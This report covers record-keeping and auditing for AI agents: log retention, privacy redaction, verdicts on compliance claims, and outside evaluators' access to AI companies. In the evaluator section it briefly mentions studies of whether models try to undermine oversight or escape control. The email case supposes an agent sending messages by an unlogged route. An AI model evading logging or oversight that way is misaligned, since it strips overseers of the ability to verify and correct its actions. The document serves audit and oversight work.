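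Buyers may find the list of 14 items for the technical documentation most useful. The provider has to justify, as applicable, which events it logs and any limits it sets for privacy. It also has to state its retention policy and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. A retailer could ask an agent's developer about these items without waiting for the final text. The required log fields are in a separate clause of the full draft, which DIN sells from €105.20 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

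CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) defines traceability under Article 12 more precisely than the Act does. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct whether the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to happen, so a fraud check that never returns an answer would count. The draft's examples are mostly sensor readings, device states and processor use, which are very different from a tool call that pays $180.

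If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. "Harm" means damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and lost property counts only if it leads to one of these. A wrong refund would rarely qualify, but an unlawful rejection by the hiring agent might.

### Guidance from Australia and Singapore

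The Australian government has added best-practice guidance on AI agents to its AI technical standard for government agencies. Under the guidance, agencies should clarify who may decide what and design workflows with defined approval points. An agency also has to manage the scope, origin, retention and deletion of an agent's memory, and secure the logs when it retires the agent. The guidance also says that agents should produce auditable logs of their reasoning so that people can review and approve their actions. An agent's stated reasons can be unreliable, so an agency should also keep its tool calls and their results.

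Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) is voluntary guidance for any organization that deploys agents. It has four parts: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. The first two parts correspond to the retailer's authorization record and named roles. The last part would mean telling Maria what the refund agent can do before she hands it a complaint.

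Australia's and Singapore's guidance differ mainly in emphasis. Australia's follows a system from design to retirement, so it covers in more detail what happens to memory and logs at the end. Singapore's starts with how responsibility is divided among people, which is more useful to a company still deciding whom to put in charge.

### Why complete records conflict with privacy

To replay the mirror claim, the retailer needs everything the model read. The photograph may show the customer's hallway, a child, or a prescription on a shelf. The customer may have typed a card number into the chat or mentioned an injury. If the order tool returns a whole purchase history, the whole history goes into the record. A retrieved file could include another customer's complaint. The system prompt is also sensitive because anyone who read it could learn how to stay just below the limits.

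EU data-protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as the data's purpose requires, and many US states also have privacy laws. The retailer has five main ways to reduce what it holds or who can see it.

| Measure | In the mirror claim | Evidence it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimization | The order tool returns order 7731 and leaves out the customer's other purchases | Nothing the agent saw, but reviewers can't use this run to look for earlier false claims |
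| Redaction | The harness replaces the customer's address and phone number in the saved copy | The model's exact input, and any instruction hidden in the deleted text |
| Separate storage | The log contains the reference F-12, and the photograph is in another system | Nothing while both survive; if the second system fails, only the reference remains |
| Access limits | Two investigators may open the photograph | Nothing from the record, but other reviewers have to trust those two |
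| Deletion | Software erases the photograph on a set date | Whether it came from an old online listing |

Data minimization is best done before the agent reads anything. If a tool never returns a customer's purchase history, the record can be complete without it, and the model can't leak it in an email. But if the agent reads the history and the logger drops it, the record no longer shows what influenced the decision.

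The harness must redact some data before it saves anything. Card-industry rules forbid shops from keeping a card's security code after the payment is authorized, and a password in a tool result has no value as evidence. For other redacted data, a consistent label is better than a blank. If the same card always becomes "card 51" within a complaint, an auditor can still check that the refund went back to the card the customer used.

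The retailer should create that code with a hash that requires a secret key, because an ordinary hash could reveal the card number. A typical card number has 16 digits. The first six identify the issuer, and the last four often appear on receipts, which leaves a million combinations for the other six. The number's built-in check rule reduces these to 100,000, and a computer can hash them all and find the match in well under a second.

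If the customer's message *m* is part of a log entry, erasing it later makes the hash chain fail verification, just as tampering would. The harness can instead generate a random value *r*, put only *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*) in the entry, and store *m* and *r* elsewhere. After both are erased, *c* remains and the chain still verifies. The random value prevents anyone who has only the log from guessing short messages such as "it arrived broken" and checking the guesses against *c*. But once *r* is erased, the retailer can't confirm that a copy of the message the customer produces later is genuine.

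Someone outside the customer service team should control access to the photographs. If the head of that team controlled access, the person answerable for the refund could decide who investigates it. The system should also log every time anyone opens a file.

### A retention plan for the refund agent

The Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply to the refund agent, so the retailer has to choose its own retention periods. Card networks generally give customers about 120 days to dispute a charge, and most US states allow four years to sue over a sale of goods. The retailer could base its periods on these two limits and have a lawyer check them against its contracts and the laws of the states where it sells.

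| Material | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, complete access tokens, card security codes | Never save | No investigator needs them, and a thief could use them |
| The agent's memory notes | 90 days | The period in the agent description |
| Messages, photographs, full model inputs and responses, tool results, stated reasons | 7 months after the complaint closes | Covers a card dispute and time to answer it |
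| Payment entries: order, amount, decision, grant, policy version, payment number | 4 years and 3 months after the complaint closes | Covers a lawsuit filed on the last day, which may take weeks to reach the shop |
| Approvals, with the screen text, response time and queue length | The same 4 years and 3 months | The supervisor may need them as long as anyone can blame her |
| Agent descriptions, authorization records, prompts and harness versions | As long as any payment entry refers to them | Without them, nobody can interpret the entry |

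A shorter period for the messages and photographs would be safer for customers but risky for investigators. Anthropic needed 72 days to find the false police tip in its own logs, so a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence before anyone looked for it. Seven months allows for a delay like that and also limits the damage from a data breach. At 10,000 refunds a month, the retailer would hold the full content of about 70,000 complaints at any time, compared with 510,000 if it kept everything for four years and three months.

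Deleting a memory note can fail because copies remain elsewhere. The agent's own copy disappears after 90 days, but if the harness fed the note to the model on day 89, another copy stays in a run record for seven more months. The different periods are defensible because the agent's copy influences future decisions, while the run record is only for review. But if a customer asks the retailer to erase the note, staff have to search both places and ask the model provider and the fraud company about their copies.

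The plan also needs a way to suspend deletion. Now that the January review has found the false photograph, the retailer may want to recover $180 from the fraud company. It should put a hold on run R-2214 until that claim is over, because the photograph would otherwise be deleted in July 2027. Anyone in the dispute should be able to request a hold, but the agent's own team should not be able to lift one.

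For an ordinary complaint such as the $38 kettle, the messages will be gone after seven months, but the payment entry will remain. A later auditor could confirm that the refund was within the limit but not judge whether the kettle was broken. The deletion software should log what it erased, when, and under which rule, so the auditor can tell scheduled deletion from an attempt to hide a mistake.

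## Checking a claim against the records

Companies make claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email" or "every action is logged". A buyer may read such a claim in a sales document, and an auditor may later have to decide whether it is true. The retailer's auditor, for example, set out to determine whether the named supervisor had approved every refund above $50 last quarter.

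Zhao and colleagues adapt a method from professional auditing. Before accountants agree to check a company's statement, international standards require them to ask whether suitable criteria exist for judging it and whether they can get the evidence. A claim about an agent is auditable if the auditor can obtain the necessary records and if somebody has settled four things before reading the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it leaves all four unsettled.

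The chapter's example is an invented firm whose agent summarizes the documents in one folder and emails them to an outside lawyer. The table shows how the firm's statement becomes an auditable claim, with a version for the refund agent beside it.

| What to settle | Email agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must first approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash | Authorization record, version 9: a supervisor must approve the order and amount if the order's refunds will total more than $50 |
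| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 | Refunds that brought an order's total above $50, 1–31 December 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent's log (agent), grants (authorization server), deliveries (mail gateway) | Run record (harness), grants (authorization server), refunds (payment processor) |
| Decision rule | Every delivery needs a matching grant | Every such refund needs a matching grant |

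The refund claim covers one month because the rules changed during the quarter. The second $40 lamp refund needed no approval under version 7 but would need it under version 8. To answer the original question, the auditor has to make a separate claim for each version.

The rewritten email claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into a message and the claim would still be true. It also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. The method tests whether an agent followed a policy but not whether the policy is good, so a buyer should compare the rewritten claim with the original statement.

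### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records establish that they include every action in scope, and that each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor has to identify what is missing.

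The claim is about every email, so one violation refutes it. Finding a compliant email proves very little, since any of the others may have broken the policy. Suppose the gateway delivered 240 emails with attachments in March and one had no approval. An auditor who checked 100 of them at random would miss it 58% of the time (140/240).

Even 240 matching emails would not support the claim if the agent could have sent another by an unrecorded route. The agent's own log cannot rule that out, because it could be identical whether or not the agent sent the extra email. An approval that appears only in the agent's log has the same weakness, since the log could look the same if nobody had approved anything.

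Professional auditors often accept a sample and ignore errors too small to matter. Zhao and colleagues use neither practice, so their "supported" verdict is stricter than a clean opinion from an accountant, and many honest companies will not be able to get it.

### The email case

The case has five states of evidence, which Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching.

| State | Evidence | Verdict | What would settle the rest |
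|---|---|---|---|
| A. Configuration only | The agent's list of tools, and an approval step in its settings | March claim undecidable | Records of what the agent sent |
| B. Three matching records | Agent, authorization server and gateway agree on one email | This email complied, but the March claim is not yet supported | A match for every other delivery |
| C. Confirmation without a grant | A click in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no grant in a complete server log | March claim contradicted | Nothing more is needed |
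| D. Lost log | An email with no grant reference, and no server log for that hour | Undecidable for this email | The missing hour of the server's log |
| E. Signed log missing an email | Three emails in the agent's log, four at the gateway | Undecidable for the fourth email | A record of which program sent it |

In state A, the settings let the agent email any address, although its job involves only one lawyer. That is worth fixing, but the settings can't show what the agent sent. A buyer who hasn't signed a contract usually has only the settings to check, because the agent hasn't done any work for them yet. The seller's claim about approvals is then a promise about the future, unless the seller can produce records from a trial or another customer.

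In state B, the authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later. It calculated the attachment's hash itself, and the result matched the grant. Three systems wrote these records separately, so the auditor has good reason to believe them.

The email in state C went to a press address. P-7 requires a grant, so the confirmation under Alvarez's account in the agent's log is not enough, even if the firm takes it to show that a person approved the email. Under the IETF working group's draft, too, a confirmation in an agent's own interface is not authorization by itself. Setting the policy in advance prevents the firm from deciding, after finding this email, that a confirmation is enough.

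The verdict depends on the server's log being complete. Because one approval can cover several later emails, the log may need to go back to February. If any part of the relevant period is missing, the missing part could have contained an approval, so the auditor can't call the email a violation.

This is the problem in state D, where the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. Someone may have approved the email during that hour. The auditor should report the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Otherwise a company could benefit from losing a log that would have proved a violation.

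In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but the gateway delivered one more email from the agent's account than the log contains. The agent may have sent the email by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for this email, but P-7 applies only to emails the agent sent, so the auditor first has to find out who sent it.

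None of the five states can show what Alvarez understood. A hash in a grant identifies an attachment precisely for a computer, but a person can't tell from it whether the file is an invoice or a confidential letter. The firm should therefore keep a record of what the approval screen displayed, as the retailer does for supervisor 27. That record would still show only what Alvarez could have read. Whether Alvarez or the firm is legally responsible for the email to the press is a separate judgment.

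Zhao and colleagues ran no agent for this case and have not tested the method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict, how many false accusations they make, and how long each check takes. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows whether two auditors with the same worksheet would agree, or how many real claims would be undecidable.

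### Six common claims

The same chapter applies the method to six claims that companies often make about agents.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it still cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | The versions of the model, tool schemas and controls in the run record match those in force | That a document about the model also covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged" | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action avoided every recorded route |
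| "A person approves every external transmission" | A valid grant, approved by a person, that covers each action and its arguments | What the approver understood |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, checked against complete records of actions and approvals | Whether the agent followed a rule that depends on interpretation |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and hashes checked against a copy of the latest hash that another party holds, plus a second record of the actions | That tampering is impossible, or that nothing happened outside both records |
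| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions" | The exact version tested, results for each source of data, a trivial method for comparison, and a repeatable run | That the agent will do as well in a new setting |

The claim that an agent followed a policy often fails because the policy is vague. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent "discloses no identifying information". A program can check whether an email contains a customer's account number, but a description such as "the dentist who moved here from Oslo" may also identify someone. The company can write a narrower rule that software can check and have people review the rest, but it should not present a good result on the narrow rule as proof that the agent followed the broad one.

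Current drafts give companies limited help with these claims. In both the July and September drafts from the IETF working group, the minimum log doesn't have to include arguments such as an email's recipient.

#### Reading an evaluation score

The last claim in the table needs a different kind of check because it rests on a test score instead of a log of actions. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this with their benchmark, CatchBench, which scores methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their task needs. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources.

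The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged configurations that have excessive permissions and *R* is the share of all such configurations that the method flags. A useless method that flags everything has *R* = 1, and its *P* equals the share *s* of configurations with excessive permissions, so it scores 2*s*/(1 + *s*). That is about 0.77 when *s* is 62% and about 0.15 when *s* is 8%.

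On CatchBench, a set of five security rules scored 0.654 overall, while flagging everything scored 0.601. The rules beat flagging everything by 0.06 to 0.26 on four sources and scored just below it on the other two. On one source, a rule that used only the order of the tools in the configuration got a perfect score, so that result reflected how the data was built.

A buyer who saw only "0.654" could not know any of this. The retailer should ask for the score on each source, alongside the score of a trivial method. It should then run its own test, since its refund agent may not resemble any of the six sources.

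### The Auditability Card

A buyer needs to know which records an agent will produce before there is a claim to check, and the Auditability Card that Nian and colleagues propose is one way to ask. Suppose the harness developer gives these invented answers to its six questions:

| The Card asks about | Developer's answer | Consequence for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions recorded | Successful tool calls, with name and time | The log has no amounts and no refused requests |
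| Phases recorded, such as approvals | Approvals, but not retries | A payment that timed out and then succeeded looks like a single attempt |
| Policies that can be checked | Which tools the agent may use | The log alone cannot settle the $500 limit |
| Chain of responsibility | The agent's identifier | The fraud agent's part in a refund is missing |
| Protection against changes | A hash chain on the developer's servers | The developer could rebuild the chain, so someone else should hold a copy of the latest hash |
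| Missing logs | No recovery | The retailer needs a second record |

The retailer can now work out which of the claims it expects to make can be checked. "A supervisor approved every refund that needed it" may still be checkable, because the payment processor has the amounts and the authorization server has the approvals. "The agent never tried to refund more than $500" can't be checked, because this log omits refused requests and the processor never receives them. The retailer could ask the developer to log refused requests, or it could buy a gateway that logs them.

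The Card covers only part of an auditable claim. In the worksheet that Zhao and colleagues fill in for the email case, the Card's answers help with the records, the decision rule and the gaps. The firm has to supply the policy, the actions and the period. The same Card could suit two retailers with different refund limits.

The answers on the developer's Card are also claims, since the developer writes them itself. Before the agent goes live, the retailer should stage a few complaints in its test shop, including a payment that times out and a request for $600. It can then compare the log with the Card. The retailer should repeat this test after a new release of the harness, since an update could change what the harness logs.

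Buyers should expect gaps, because Nian and colleagues reviewed existing approaches and found none that covered all five dimensions and only two that offered any protection against tampering. A developer that admits several of its answers are weak may be more honest than its competitors.

### When outsiders cannot see the records

In the email case, all three records belong to the same firm. Its identity team exports the grants and its IT department exports the deliveries, so neither comes from the team that runs the agent. An outside buyer still has to trust the firm to hand over complete files, so Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain each record.

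Frontier AI companies are working out similar terms with outside evaluators. METR worked under two very different arrangements with Anthropic this autumn. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it redacted nothing. Reviewers in this position can judge whether a report's argument is coherent, but can't check it against the underlying records.

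The other arrangement gave METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

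This gives the evaluators more evidence, but the public may not see it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but they know where they are doing so.

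Apollo Research, another evaluator, has secured a similar right from OpenAI to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with defined rules of access, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control.

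Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing such assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this kind of plan is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection is much weaker for refunds and emails, where a company can state the rule and count the actions, but it is a good reason not to expect the worksheet to settle whether a frontier model is safe.

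The retailer will never get employee-like access to its harness developer, but it can negotiate a narrower right to see the internal transcripts of its own agent's runs. The contract should specify:

- an inventory of every run and every place where transcripts are stored
- whether the auditor gets all transcripts or a sample, and who chooses the sample
- how soon the developer must deliver them, and in what format
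- who may redact them, for what reasons, and how the developer marks each redaction
- whether the auditor may tell others what the developer withheld

The inventory comes first because even the company that holds the transcripts can overlook some of them, as Anthropic did when it searched for security incidents. Marking each redaction matters because an auditor could otherwise mistake a blank for a field that the harness never recorded. If the developer blacks out the approver's identifier on a $180 refund and no other record contains it, the auditor should report that refund as undecidable and state that the developer withheld the field.
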